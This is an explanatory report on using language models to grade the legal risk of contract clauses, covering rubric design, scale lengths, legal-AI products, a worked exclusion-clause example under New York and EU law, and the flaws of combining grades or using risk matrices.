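# Using language models to grade legal risk in contract clauses: consistency, calibration and agreement with lawyers

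## What is a legal risk grade, and why ask a language model for one?

A contract is a set of promises that a court can enforce, and a clause is one provision of it, such as a cap on damages or a choice of governing law. Legal risk is the chance that a clause turns out badly for a particular party, combined with how much that party would lose. The clause may fail in court when the party needs it, or it may work as written and leave the party with a loss it didn't account for. A legal risk grade expresses a judgement about this risk as one level on a fixed scale, usually green, yellow and red, or 1 to 5.

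A single colour can cover several different concerns, including validity (how likely a court is to enforce the clause as written), liability exposure (how large a loss the clause could put on a named party) and remediability (how easily someone could fix a defect before or after signature). A clause can easily rate badly on one of these and well on another. For example, a ban on working for competitors may be unenforceable but expose nobody to a loss, while a valid promise to cover a customer's losses can bankrupt a supplier.

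Zuva, a company that sells contract-analysis software, describes contract risk scoring as grading agreements or clauses on some predetermined view of what counts as risk. That view can't be read off the clause itself, because an exclusivity clause, for example, is a risk to the company it binds and a benefit to the company it protects. For a limit on liability, the wording matters more than whether the clause is present, since sellers worry about having no cap and buyers worry about a cap so low that they could recover almost nothing. A grade of "red" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which party faces the risk and whose standards were used.

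### The scale and the model

Green, yellow and red form an ordinal scale, a set of levels that have an order but no defined distances between them. An average of these grades therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the colours. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 makes one green and one red average to yellow. Numbering them 1, 2 and 10 keeps the same order, but the same pair then averages 5.5, nearly halfway from yellow to red. Scales from 1 to 5 have the same problem, though it is harder to notice because their levels already look like numbers. Risk matrices rely on this appearance when they multiply a severity level by a likelihood level.

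Zuva gives a toy example that goes the other way, from points to colours. An exclusivity or non-compete clause scores five points, a missing insurance requirement three, and each missing compliance term, such as an anti-bribery clause, one. A contract is red at four points or more, orange at one to four, and green at zero. A contract that lacks an insurance requirement and an anti-bribery clause therefore scores four and is both red and orange. Zuva calls the example very oversimplified, and the overlap is only a slip, but it occurs at the boundary between two levels, where any grading scheme is weakest. The point values, such as five for exclusivity, are also a matter of opinion.

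A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. To get a grade, a user writes a prompt that contains the clause, the side the client is on, a rubric (written instructions that define the levels) and often the rest of the contract. The model's continuation then includes a word such as "yellow", often after several paragraphs of reasons. Researchers call a model used this way a model judge and the practice LLM-as-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model".

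The model generates the grade as text, in the same way as the reasons around it, rather than looking up a risk score. Because the software commonly picks tokens with some randomness, a clause near the boundary between two grades can come out yellow on one run and red on the next.

A legal department's rubric usually draws on a playbook, which records the wording the company prefers, the fallbacks it will accept in negotiation and the terms it always refuses.

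### Why anyone wants a colour

The demand for risk grades comes mostly from the volume of contracts. OpenAI (2025) reported that its contract reviewers went from handling hundreds of agreements a month to more than a thousand in under six months, with one new hire. Uber negotiates thousands a year, according to FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026), a Japanese technology blog's account of Uber's engineering post. A colour grade can help lawyers decide which contracts to review first, while a careful memo on each one would leave them with as much to read as before.

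In the usual arrangement, as Zuva describes it, staff sign low-risk contracts without the law department, an outside review service takes the medium ones, and named in-house lawyers read the rest. A company can also use the grades to decide which of its old contracts to repair first, and a buyer can use them to see what it would inherit with an acquisition. Rokt, an e-commerce technology company, automated the sorting of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs, in which parties promise to keep shared information secret) partly because its human reviewers classified them inconsistently. Rokt's *Automated NDA Triage* reports that consistency then improved, but gives no measurement of the reviewers before or of the model after.

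Legal departments have adopted generative AI quickly. In a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity, 87% of general counsel, the heads of companies' legal departments, reported that their teams used it, up from 44% the year before. The survey is cited in *Claude for the legal industry*, a deployment guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Contract clause identification was among the leading uses, at 63%, but this figure does not show how many departments use a model to grade clauses.

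### Products that grade

The clearest example is an add-on for Claude, which Anthropic's *Legal* describes as having two commands. One reviews a contract clause by clause against the user's playbook, flags clauses green, yellow or red, and suggests edits. The other sorts incoming NDAs into three routes. Anthropic's *triage-nda* lists these as green for standard approval, yellow for review by counsel and red for full legal review.

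Under Anthropic's *NDA Review*, a more detailed set of instructions, only an NDA graded green can be signed without a lawyer's review. The model may grade an NDA green only if it meets every position in a playbook that an attorney has reviewed. If positions are missing, the instructions call for yellow. An NDA that also contains, for example, a licence or a ban on poaching staff gets at least a yellow, however ordinary its confidentiality terms. If the grade is red, the process stops, the summary goes to the general counsel or another named person, and the user must not tell the other side that the company will sign. The model also grades each flagged item for legal risk, on a different scale of four colours, and separately for business friction.

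Anthropic's plugin page says that licensed attorneys should review all outputs, but the green route is meant to spare them the reading. The NDA instructions partly resolve this tension by having the lawyer do the work earlier, in the playbook. They also require the model to ask a user who is not a lawyer whether an attorney has looked at the document, and to wait for an explicit yes before signature.

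The meaning of green varies, even within one company's tools. The *Contract Review Skill* in the skills.sh directory, a copy of Anthropic's instructions for general contract review, defines green as acceptable, yellow as negotiate and red as escalate, and uses general commercial standards if the user has no playbook. The NDA instructions forbid green without a playbook. A green under the NDA instructions therefore means that a contract satisfies positions an attorney has checked, while a green under the general instructions may mean only that a clause looks commercially ordinary.

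LegalZoom, an American company that sells legal services online, has a similar plugin. Anthropic's *LegalZoom* says the plugin flags critical clauses and possible issues in red, yellow or green, attaches confidence scores to its analysis and can refer the user to one of LegalZoom's attorneys. Other schemes use words instead of colours. A playbook check in Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* marks each clause "standard", "fallback", "deviation" or "missing". These labels are only partly ordinal. The first three run in order of distance from the company's preferred wording, but "missing" has no natural place in the sequence, because a company may welcome the absence of a non-compete but may be badly exposed without a liability cap.

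*Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Microsoft was the fourth large AI company in five months to launch a dedicated legal product, after Anthropic in May 2026, Google in August and OpenAI in September. Microsoft's product reviews agreements against playbooks, identifies terms that need attention and proposes edits. Uber's in-house tool similarly puts risk markers on clauses that need a closer look, and its lawyers decide on every edit. Such a marker is a grade with two levels, flagged or not flagged, and can be wrong in the same ways as a colour grade.

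None of this shows a buyer how good the grades are. The plugin descriptions from Anthropic and LegalZoom give no accuracy figures. Microsoft says that users of an early version kept about 70% of its suggested edits, but that measures whether lawyers found the wording useful, and Ambrogi notes that Microsoft released no results on an independent legal benchmark. Uber reports that its tool's decisions are 91% accurate, but FORSMILE points out that Uber does not say how many decisions it checked or against what. The tool's design is more informative than that figure. It applies fixed rules, which return the same answer every time, to the company's non-negotiable policies, and uses the model only where there is room to negotiate.

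### Finding, classifying, grading, predicting

Four tasks are often called contract analysis. This invented clause shows how they differ: "Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding three months."

Finding the clause means locating that sentence in an eighty-page agreement. Classifying it means labelling it "limitation of liability". Both tasks can be done from the text alone, and two competent lawyers will nearly always agree on the answers.

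Grading a clause requires knowing about the deal and which party the grade is for. If the buyer pays $2,000 a month, the supplier's liability is capped at $6,000. Whether that deserves a green or a red depends on how much damage the supplier could cause. The cap hardly matters for an office plant service, but if the supplier hosts the buyer's customer database, it could leave the buyer with almost the whole loss. The supplier would grade the same clause green in both cases. Zuva lists this among the difficulties of automated scoring, because software has to work out what a clause means as well as detect it, and often cannot tell which party is which without outside knowledge of the deal.

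Predicting how a dispute would end requires still more information. Whether a court would uphold the $6,000 cap after a data breach depends on which country's or state's law applies, how the supplier behaved and what the parties can prove, and most of those facts do not exist when the contract is signed. A grade for validity resembles this task because it concerns what a court would do, but it judges the clause in general rather than in one lawsuit. Most contracts never reach court, so for most clauses there is no outcome to check the grade against. A clause that never causes trouble may still have been risky enough to deserve a red grade.

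So a high score on one task is weak evidence about the next. Errors also accumulate across tasks. If a tool finds 95 of every 100 dangerous clauses and grades 90% of those correctly, it delivers about 86 correct grades. The five clauses it missed get no grade, and in a report that lists only problems, they look the same as safe clauses. The early tasks can still be useful without the later ones. OpenAI's contract agent, for example, doesn't judge legal risk, but it turns contracts into structured data and explains why a term is non-standard, so that finance staff can confirm how the company should account for the revenue.

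### What a grade has to survive

A hypothetical NDA contains this sentence: "For twelve months after disclosure, the Recipient shall not solicit or engage any employee of the Discloser." Under the recipient's playbook, a ban on soliciting staff is tolerable for up to six months, and a ban on hiring them is never acceptable. A salesperson asks a model to grade the NDA. The model interprets "engage" as another word for approaching people and returns yellow because twelve months exceeds six. An hour later, a colleague submits the same file with the same instructions. This time the model interprets "engage" as "hire" and returns red.

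Both readings are defensible, but under rules like those in Anthropic's NDA instructions, they lead to different handling. After a yellow grade, the salesperson gets a one-line edit and the name of an approver, who looks at that sentence and can release the NDA for signature. After a red grade, the file goes to the general counsel, nobody opens a record for it in the contract system, and the deal waits. Each employee sees only one colour and can't tell that another run would have produced the other. Here the inconsistency causes a delay or misdirects a lawyer's attention. If the grade had varied between green and yellow, chance would have decided whether any lawyer saw the document.

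A legal team can check whether a grade is repeatable without a lawyer's help, by submitting the same clause many times and counting how often it gets each grade. Repeatability alone is little evidence that the grades are correct, because a model that answers "yellow" to every clause is also perfectly repeatable.

Checking whether a model's grades match expert judgement requires reference grades from lawyers who have read the same clauses under the same rubric. It also raises the question of how well those lawyers agree with one another. Rokt's complaint about its own reviewers suggests that the human standard varies too.

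A model and a lawyer can agree on every grade and both be wrong, so grades also need to be checked against outcomes. If a rubric defines red as "a court would probably refuse to enforce this", courts should refuse to enforce most of the red clauses that come before them. Confidence scores like LegalZoom's can be checked in the same way, and about nine in ten of the grades given 90% confidence should prove right. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the company's statement of its Word tool's limits, warns that apparent confidence in the output does not indicate legal accuracy. It adds that the tool does not take account of jurisdiction by default. This is a serious gap when judging validity, because a non-compete that binds an employee in one American state can be void in another.

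## What must a scale for validity, liability exposure and remediability define?

A rubric has to specify which party faces the risk, which law applies and what kind of loss the grader should consider. No professional body appears to have published a standard that settles these points for validity, liability exposure and remediability together. The closest thing is a research prompt from *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a group of language models that revises contracts. In one step, the system grades each risk A, B or C (high, medium or low) on those three dimensions and on the balance of control between the parties.

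Some of the anchors are concrete. For exposure, a clause with no liability cap is an A, a cap above the contract price is a B, and a clear cap at or below the price is a C. But the question does not specify whose exposure is being graded. The clause "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances" effectively caps the provider's liability at zero, which is below any price, so it fits the description of low exposure. That is correct for the provider, but the customer is highly exposed because it would bear the whole loss.

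The prompt also tells the model to grade "based solely on this content", which leaves out the governing law and the other clauses. Xu and colleagues report one failure in which the wider system advised adding a statement about "consideration" (something given in exchange for a promise) to a contract under German law, which has no such requirement. They report no comparison of the A, B and C grades with lawyers' grades. Their appendix on settings gives the four dimensions different names, so it is unclear whether validity or liability has the heaviest weight.

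### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an illustration, and its thresholds are choices that another drafter could reasonably make differently.

| Level | Validity: chance that a court enforces the clause as written against a stated claim | Liability exposure: largest realistic loss to a named party, as a share of contract value | Remediability: easiest step that would still cure the defect |
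|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 90% | Up to 10% | Redrafting before signature |
| 2 | Over 50%, up to 90% | Over 10%, up to 100% | Amendment after signature |
| 3 | Over 10%, up to 50% | Over 100%, up to 1,000% | Severance, in which a court strikes out the bad part and enforces the rest |
| 4 | 10% or less | Over 1,000%, or no limit | None |

The validity column refers to a stated claim because many clauses are enforceable against some claims but not others. For example, a court may enforce an exclusion of liability if the supplier caused the damage carelessly, but not if it did so deliberately. If the claim isn't stated, two graders could give different grades that are both correct, because one assumed carelessness and the other assumed deliberate damage.

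The scale must also define "contract value". If a customer pays $24,000 a year for five years, a $100,000 loss is 417% of one year's fees (level 3) but 83% of the fees for the whole term (level 2). Either percentage measures the loss relative to the deal, not how much it hurts the party that bears it, since a loss that would close a small company may barely affect a bank.

Xu and colleagues use "remediability" to mean how hard it would be to put things right after the harm has happened, rather than how hard it is to repair the clause. Suppose a clause lets a supplier publish a customer's trade secrets. Deleting one line before signature fixes it, so it gets a 1 on the scale above. Xu and colleagues would give it an A, their highest risk, because nothing restores a secret after publication. Both measures are useful, but a rubric that doesn't define "remediability" will produce scores that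 mix the two.

A medical scale provides a good example of how to write anchors. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades AI-written health advice from 0 to 5 and ties each level to a harm. Level 2 harm is mild and reversible, level 3 could require medical treatment, and level 5 is life-threatening if the patient acts without supervision. The model judge must pick the matching description and may not interpolate. It grades the harm that could follow from the advice, whether or not the advice is factually correct. Anchors for liability exposure should likewise describe the potential loss, whether or not the clause is valid.

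### One clause, four sets of grades

The exclusion clause above could appear in either of two hypothetical deals. In the first, a company would pay a provider $2,000 a month for one year, $24,000 in total, to host its customer database. New York law governs the contract, and nobody has signed it yet. The stated claim is that the provider carelessly loses the data, costing the company $300,000. In the second, a household in Spain pays €120 a year for an app that controls its boiler, on standard terms it has already accepted with a click. The stated claim is that the app's provider carelessly issues a software update that lets the pipes freeze, flooding the flat and causing €12,000 of damage.

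| Grade is for | Validity | Liability exposure | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Provider to the business | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Consumer | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Provider to the consumer | 4 | 4 | 2 |

New York courts generally enforce clauses between businesses that exclude liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. This clause bars the customer from recovering any damages, which its lawyers could contest, so a 2 for validity seems safer than a 1. If the clause holds, the customer bears a loss of 12.5 times the contract value and the provider pays nothing. Remediability is 1 for both sides because either can still propose new wording.

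Even with a remediability grade of 1, the clause may need more than the usual repair. Suppose the parties replace the exclusion with a common compromise, a cap equal to twelve months' fees. The customer can then recover $24,000 but still bears $276,000, or 11.5 times the contract value, so its exposure grade stays at 4. The cap would have to reach $60,000 to bring that grade down to 3, and $276,000 to bring it down to 2.

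The consumer's position depends on EU Directive 93/13. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) explains that the directive makes a term unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The paper counts limits on liability for gross negligence among the few terms that are certainly unfair, and the exclusion of "any damages under any circumstances" covers gross negligence. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term into a lawful one. Therefore none of the exclusion binds the consumer, even for ordinary carelessness, and the provider owes the household 100 times its annual fee.

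A validity grade of 4 is bad for the provider, who relies on the clause, and good for the household. A dashboard that shows both sides' lawyers the same red cell would mislead one of them. An exclusion decides who pays for the damage but doesn't reduce it, so when the clause is invalid, the customer's exposure falls and the provider's rises by the same amount. A provider that set its price assuming it would never pay may have been better off with a narrower clause that a court would uphold.

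These exposure grades assume that a court reaches whichever outcome the validity grade makes more likely, so they can jump when the chance of enforcement crosses 50%. If a lawyer puts that chance at 51%, the business customer's exposure is 4, and at 49% it is 1. A rubric can avoid the jump by asking for two exposure grades, one if the clause is enforced and one if it isn't. That seems preferable when a model does the grading, because a mistake about validity would not affect the exposure grades.

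The consumer's exposure score of 1 is also correct only if somebody enforces the law. Lippi and colleagues point out that most consumers never take their disputes to court. A household that reads the clause, believes it and gives up bears the whole €12,000, even though the clause has no legal effect.

### Facts that the clause does not contain

Most of these grades would change with facts that are not in the clause. If English law governs the hosting deal and the exclusion is in the provider's standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally subjects it to a test of reasonableness, and bars it for death or injury caused by negligence. A blanket exclusion would probably fail, which would move validity from 2 to 3, lower the customer's exposure from 4 to 1, and raise the provider's from 1 to 4.

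The exposure grade also depends on the size of the deal. At $40,000 a month, the same $300,000 loss is 62.5% of a year's fees, and the customer's exposure is 2. If another clause required the provider to reimburse the costs of a data loss and stated that this promise overrides the exclusion, most of the exposure would shift back to the provider. The consumer grades depend on who the customer is, because the directive does not protect a shopkeeper who buys the boiler app for the shop. The business customer's remediability grade goes from 1 to 2 once it signs, because the provider then has little reason to agree to an amendment.

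A model that gets only the clause has to guess at all of this, so the rubric should list the facts a grader needs and let the model answer "cannot grade" when any of them is missing.

Some evidence suggests that the type of customer matters in practice. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four language models draft clauses for business, consumer and government contracts. A panel of three models then graded the drafts from 1 (production-ready) to 5 (highly litigious) on nine dimensions, with legal soundness separate from risk allocation. The overall grade was 4 for 27.2% of the consumer clauses, 22.0% of the business clauses and 19.3% of the government clauses. Because models did the grading and people reviewed only about a tenth of the output, these figures are better evidence of a difference between customer types than of how many clauses were defective.

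### Fairness levels with rules for each clause type

CLAUDETTE, the project that Lippi and colleagues describe, avoids several of these problems because it grades only fairness to consumers under EU law, so the party and the body of law are fixed. The team labelled the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including 296 clauses that limit liability. They graded clauses as 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair), and wrote separate rules for eight types of clause. Five of these types show how much the rules vary.

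| Clause type | Clearly fair | Potentially unfair | Clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Affirms liability that the provider cannot exclude | Excludes broad kinds of loss, such as lost data, or relies on a phrase like "to the fullest extent permissible by law" | Excludes liability for physical injury, intentional harm or gross negligence |
| Jurisdiction | Consumer can sue at home | No rule | Disputes go to courts elsewhere |
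| Choice of law | Law of the consumer's country | Any other law | No rule |
| Termination by the provider | No rule | Only for listed reasons | At any time for any reason, or without notice |
| Changes by the provider | No rule | Always | No rule |

Under these rules, the exclusion in the boiler app's terms gets a 3, because "any damages" includes damages for injury. The rules can conflict. A licence from the games company Rovio excludes damages for personal injury "to the extent permitted by law", so one rule gives it a 2 for the qualifying phrase and another gives it a 3 for the injury. Lippi and colleagues labelled it 3, which shows by example that the rule with the higher grade takes priority. A model given the rules without the example would have to infer this.

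The middle level, 2, has two meanings. For termination, it marks a milder version of a bad clause. Every clause about changes to the service also gets a 2, but there it reflects doubt about the law, because the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question. A team would want to respond differently to each, perhaps by negotiating the first and asking for legal research on the second. Since every clause about changes gets the same label, a model can grade that type perfectly just by recognising it, without judging fairness.

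The labels on some sentences make sense only when read together. Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, and that sentence received a 3. The next sentence, which exempted consumers whose own law lets them sue locally, received a 1. The exemption removes the problem for a customer in Spain, but a tool that reported the label of the worst sentence would still show a 3.

Later users of the data often drop the distinction between 2 and 3. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of text-classification tasks, labels clauses only as potentially unfair or not. Success at that task does not show whether a model can distinguish a clause that courts have already condemned from one they have yet to consider.

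### Words that stand for probabilities

For decades, American tax advisers have used set phrases in tax opinions to state how likely a client's tax treatment is to survive a challenge. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five, from least to most confident: reasonable basis, substantial authority, more likely than not, should, and will.

As far as the Treasury's rules show, the government has put a number on only one of these standards. *Substantial authority*, an older tax regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "more likely than not" as a greater than 50% likelihood of being upheld in litigation. It places substantial authority between that standard and reasonable basis, without giving a figure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes reasonable basis as significantly higher than "not frivolous".

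The other percentages come from practitioners, who don't always agree. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts reasonable basis at 20% or 25%, substantial authority at about 40% and "should" at about 60%, and describes "will" as nearly assured. The same firm's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* puts reasonable basis at roughly one in three. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at 10% to 20%. A client who hears "reasonable basis" could therefore think the chance of winning is anywhere from one in ten to one in three. The levels are also unevenly spaced. On Wood LLP's figures, "should" is only slightly stronger than "more likely than not" but far weaker than "will".

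The ladder works despite the vague numbers because most of its levels have consequences. According to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*, "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations, but the levels below it correspond to protections from penalties. The Tax Adviser explains that people who prepare returns generally need substantial authority for a position, but a reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses it, and a tax shelter has to meet "more likely than not". Advisers may disagree about whether substantial authority means 35% or 45%, but they know what it allows them to do.

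Accounting has a similar scale for contingent losses, such as those from a lawsuit that a company may lose. The American standard, ASC 450, defines "probable" as likely to occur, "remote" as having a slight chance of occurring, and "reasonably possible" as anything in between. It gives no percentages. A company generally records a probable loss in its accounts if it can estimate the amount, discloses a reasonably possible loss in the notes, and usually does neither for a remote one. The international standard, IAS 37, defines "probable" as more likely than not, which implies a threshold of 50%. American accountants usually read "likely" as a higher threshold, so a loss with a 55% chance of occurring can be probable under IAS 37 but only reasonably possible under ASC 450.

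A rubric is ambiguous in the same way if the model must judge whether a clause is "probably enforceable". The percentages in the illustrative scale define what each grade means, but for most clauses there are too few court decisions to tell an 85% chance of enforcement from a 92% one.

### How many levels?

A longer scale can record finer differences, but only if graders can see them. No experiment seems to have compared scale lengths for contract risk, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

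Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the factual errors of 21 language models on a nine-level scale, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Two model judges from a pool of eight graded each answer. Over the 60,568 answers that received both grades, the judges' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.374. This measure is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large gaps most. Three human experts used the same scale on 519 answers, and each pair's kappa was about 0.65, so having nine levels does not by itself make a scale unusable. The human and model figures are only loosely comparable, however, because Wang chose the human sample to cover the whole range of severity, and a wide spread of cases tends to raise kappa.

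Wang ranked the models by how often their errors were serious rather than minor, then merged the scale's nine levels into seven and into five. The new rankings correlated with the original at only 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. The change in ranking matters to a researcher studying the shape of a distribution over thousands of answers, but much less to a legal team deciding who should read a contract.

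*PersistBench* (2026) compared scale lengths, although on only 30 samples. Three model judges agreed exactly on 40.0% of the samples with a five-point rubric, 33.3% with seven points, 6.7% with nine and 13.3% with ten. Much of this drop may come simply from having more levels to choose from, since three judges choosing at random would all agree 4% of the time on five levels and 1% on ten. The variance of the grades, adjusted for the length of the scale, changed much less, rising from 0.073 at five points to 0.088 at ten. The experiment favours five points over longer scales, but it didn't test shorter ones.

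*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) replaced a three-point scale for conversation quality with five-point and seven-point scales. The model judges were modestly more reliable with five points, but seven brought no consistent further gain and sometimes made them less reliable. Research on human raters is more mixed. Some of the studies reviewed in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025) found little benefit beyond five categories, and one favoured seven.

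A scale's numeric range can also affect agreement, apart from how many levels the scale has. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models grade 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human and average model grades was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the result doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven.

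Trying to write the anchors can show a drafter that a scale has too many levels. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, set out to describe five levels for each criterion a model would judge. For some criteria, the distinctions were so fine that even human experts would have struggled to apply them, so the report used yes or no instead.

A scale can also have a level that is almost never used. In Narayanan and Singh's study, only seven of almost 9,000 drafted clauses received a 5, so their five-level scale effectively had four levels. Signed contracts might contain more clauses that bad, which a legal team can check by grading a few hundred clauses from its own. The team should also check that it handles clauses at each level differently. If the same lawyer reads every clause graded 2 or 3 and does the same thing with it, the team isn't using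 the distinction between those grades.

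## Can grades on separate dimensions be combined into one score?

A legal team deciding which clause to read first needs a single ranking, which three separate grades don't provide. The simplest ways to combine the grades are to multiply them, average them or keep only the worst. The table shows the result of each rule for the blanket exclusion of liability in the hosting and boiler examples, using the grades from the illustrative four-level scale.

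| Grade is for | Validity, exposure, remediability | Product | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 2, 4, 1 | 8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Provider to the business | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Consumer | 4, 1, 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Provider to the consumer | 4, 4, 2 | 32 | 3.3 | 4 |

Under every rule, the consumer scores at least as high as the business customer. Yet the consumer should recover the whole loss, while the business customer would bear 12.5 times the contract value. The problem is the validity grade, where a 4 favors the customer. Reversing the validity scale for both customers gives the consumer 1, 1, 3 and the business customer 3, 4, 1, and all three rules then give the business customer the higher score. So before a team combines any grades, it must check that a high grade is bad for the same party on every dimension.

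The dimensions also overlap. The exposure grade is already based on the court ruling that the validity grade predicts, so multiplying the two counts the chance of enforcement twice.

### What each rule assumes

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the arithmetic they support. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies his classification to risk grades. Ordinal scales support only comparisons. Adding and subtracting require known distances between levels, as with temperature. Multiplying and dividing also require a true zero, as with weight or probability.

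An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. On the illustrative exposure scale, the first step comes at 10% of the contract value and the second at 1,000%. An average also fixes how many points on one dimension offset a point on another. Weights can change that rate but don't justify it. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army scheme that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6 without saying why. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted levels, but the scores in the Army's matrix are weighted averages. For example, an almost certain event (5) with negligible consequences (1) scores 2.6, which is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1. If the weighted levels were multiplied, the weights would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every score by 0.24.

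Multiplying the grades treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2. The result also depends on where the numbering starts. If the illustrative scale ran from 0 to 3, the business customer's grades would be 1, 3 and 0. Their product would be zero, so a potentially ruinous clause would appear to carry no risk because somebody could still redraft it.

Taking the worst grade as the overall score uses only the order of the levels within each dimension, so clauses keep the same ranking if the levels are renumbered in the same way on every dimension. But it assumes that a 4 is equally serious on every dimension. A trivial drafting error that nobody can correct gets a 4 for remediability, so it receives the same overall score as a clause that imposes unlimited liability.

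### Severity times likelihood

Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill*, a published set of instructions for Claude, has it multiply a severity grade by a likelihood grade. Severity runs from 1 to 5 and depends mostly on the possible loss as a share of the contract's value. Level 2 is under 1%, level 3 is 1–5%, level 4 is 5–25% and level 5 is over 25%. Likelihood runs from 1 ("remote") to 5 ("almost certain"). The product determines the colour assigned to the risk.

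| Score | Colour | Combinations, of 25 | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Green | 8 | Accept the risk, with no escalation |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 7 | Assign an owner, reduce the risk, review monthly |
| 10–15 | Orange | 6 | Brief the head of legal or senior counsel, review weekly |
| 16–25 | Red | 4 | Brief the general counsel, executives or board, hire outside counsel |

Anthropic calls the framework a starting point that organisations should adapt, but many users may not adapt it. The skills.sh directory entry for the same file, *Legal Risk Assessment Skill*, shows about 1,100 installs a week.

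The skill gives no probabilities for its likelihood levels, so a user has to guess which level fits a given chance. Suppose a contract worth $1,000,000 could lead to either of two losses, and a 5% chance counts as remote and a 95% chance as almost certain. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its chance, which is the average loss over many such contracts.

| Possible loss | Assumed chance | Severity × likelihood | Colour | Expected loss |
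|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 5% | 5 × 1 = 5 | Yellow | $30,000 |
| $5,000 | 95% | 2 × 5 = 10 | Orange | $4,750 |

The $5,000 problem scores twice as high as the possible $600,000 loss, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large. The head of legal hears about the $5,000 problem and reviews it weekly, while the larger loss gets a monthly check. A model that called a 5% chance "unlikely" instead of "remote", a near-synonym, would double the larger loss's score to 5 × 2 = 10, the same as the smaller problem's.

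Defining the words with numbers would help here. Anthropic's severity thresholds of 1%, 5% and 25% rise fivefold at each step. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods, spaces its five likelihood levels in the same way: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. On that scale, a 5% chance is on the border between levels 3 and 4, so the larger loss would score 15 or 20. The smaller loss would still score 10, so the two would be in the right order.

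Multiplying the levels would still be wrong, though. If each level stands for five times as much as the level below, every step up on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about five, so expected loss rises with the sum of the levels, not their product. A critical but remote risk (severity 5, likelihood 1) has a sum of 6, and a moderate, unlikely one (severity 3, likelihood 2) has a sum of 5. Their products are 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds its levels, which Krisper describes as logarithmic.

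Changing the likelihood scale can't fix the top severity level, which has no upper limit. The hosting customer's $300,000 loss on a $24,000 contract gets a severity of 5, and so would a loss of $6,001. The skill's own examples also don't always fit its formula. They rate an uncapped indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) "in a material area" as orange, but if the event that triggers the indemnity is remote, the score can't exceed 5, which is yellow.

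### How a matrix can reverse the order

Risk matrices, which rate risks by likelihood and severity, are common in engineering, public health and defence. The best-known critique of them, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If severe risks tend to be rare, its ratings can be worse than random.

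The simplest risk matrix has four cells. Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. The matrix rates a risk high if both are high, low if neither is, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, so the most severe problems are the rarest. A problem with a severity of 0.35 then has a frequency of 0.40. The matrix rates it low, and the product of severity and frequency is 0.14. A problem with a severity of 0.10 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium, but the product is only 0.065. When severity and frequency are related this way, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so a team deciding which of two such risks is larger would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix.

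Contracts plausibly follow this pattern, since late deliveries are common and usually cause small losses, while catastrophic data losses are rare. It is less clear how often the reversal happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but every risk the matrix rated medium was still larger than every risk it rated low. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented cases from a curve they had fitted to the data. However, the low band contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers had also chosen the severity values themselves, in powers of ten, so the "true" risks were partly a matter of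 judgement.

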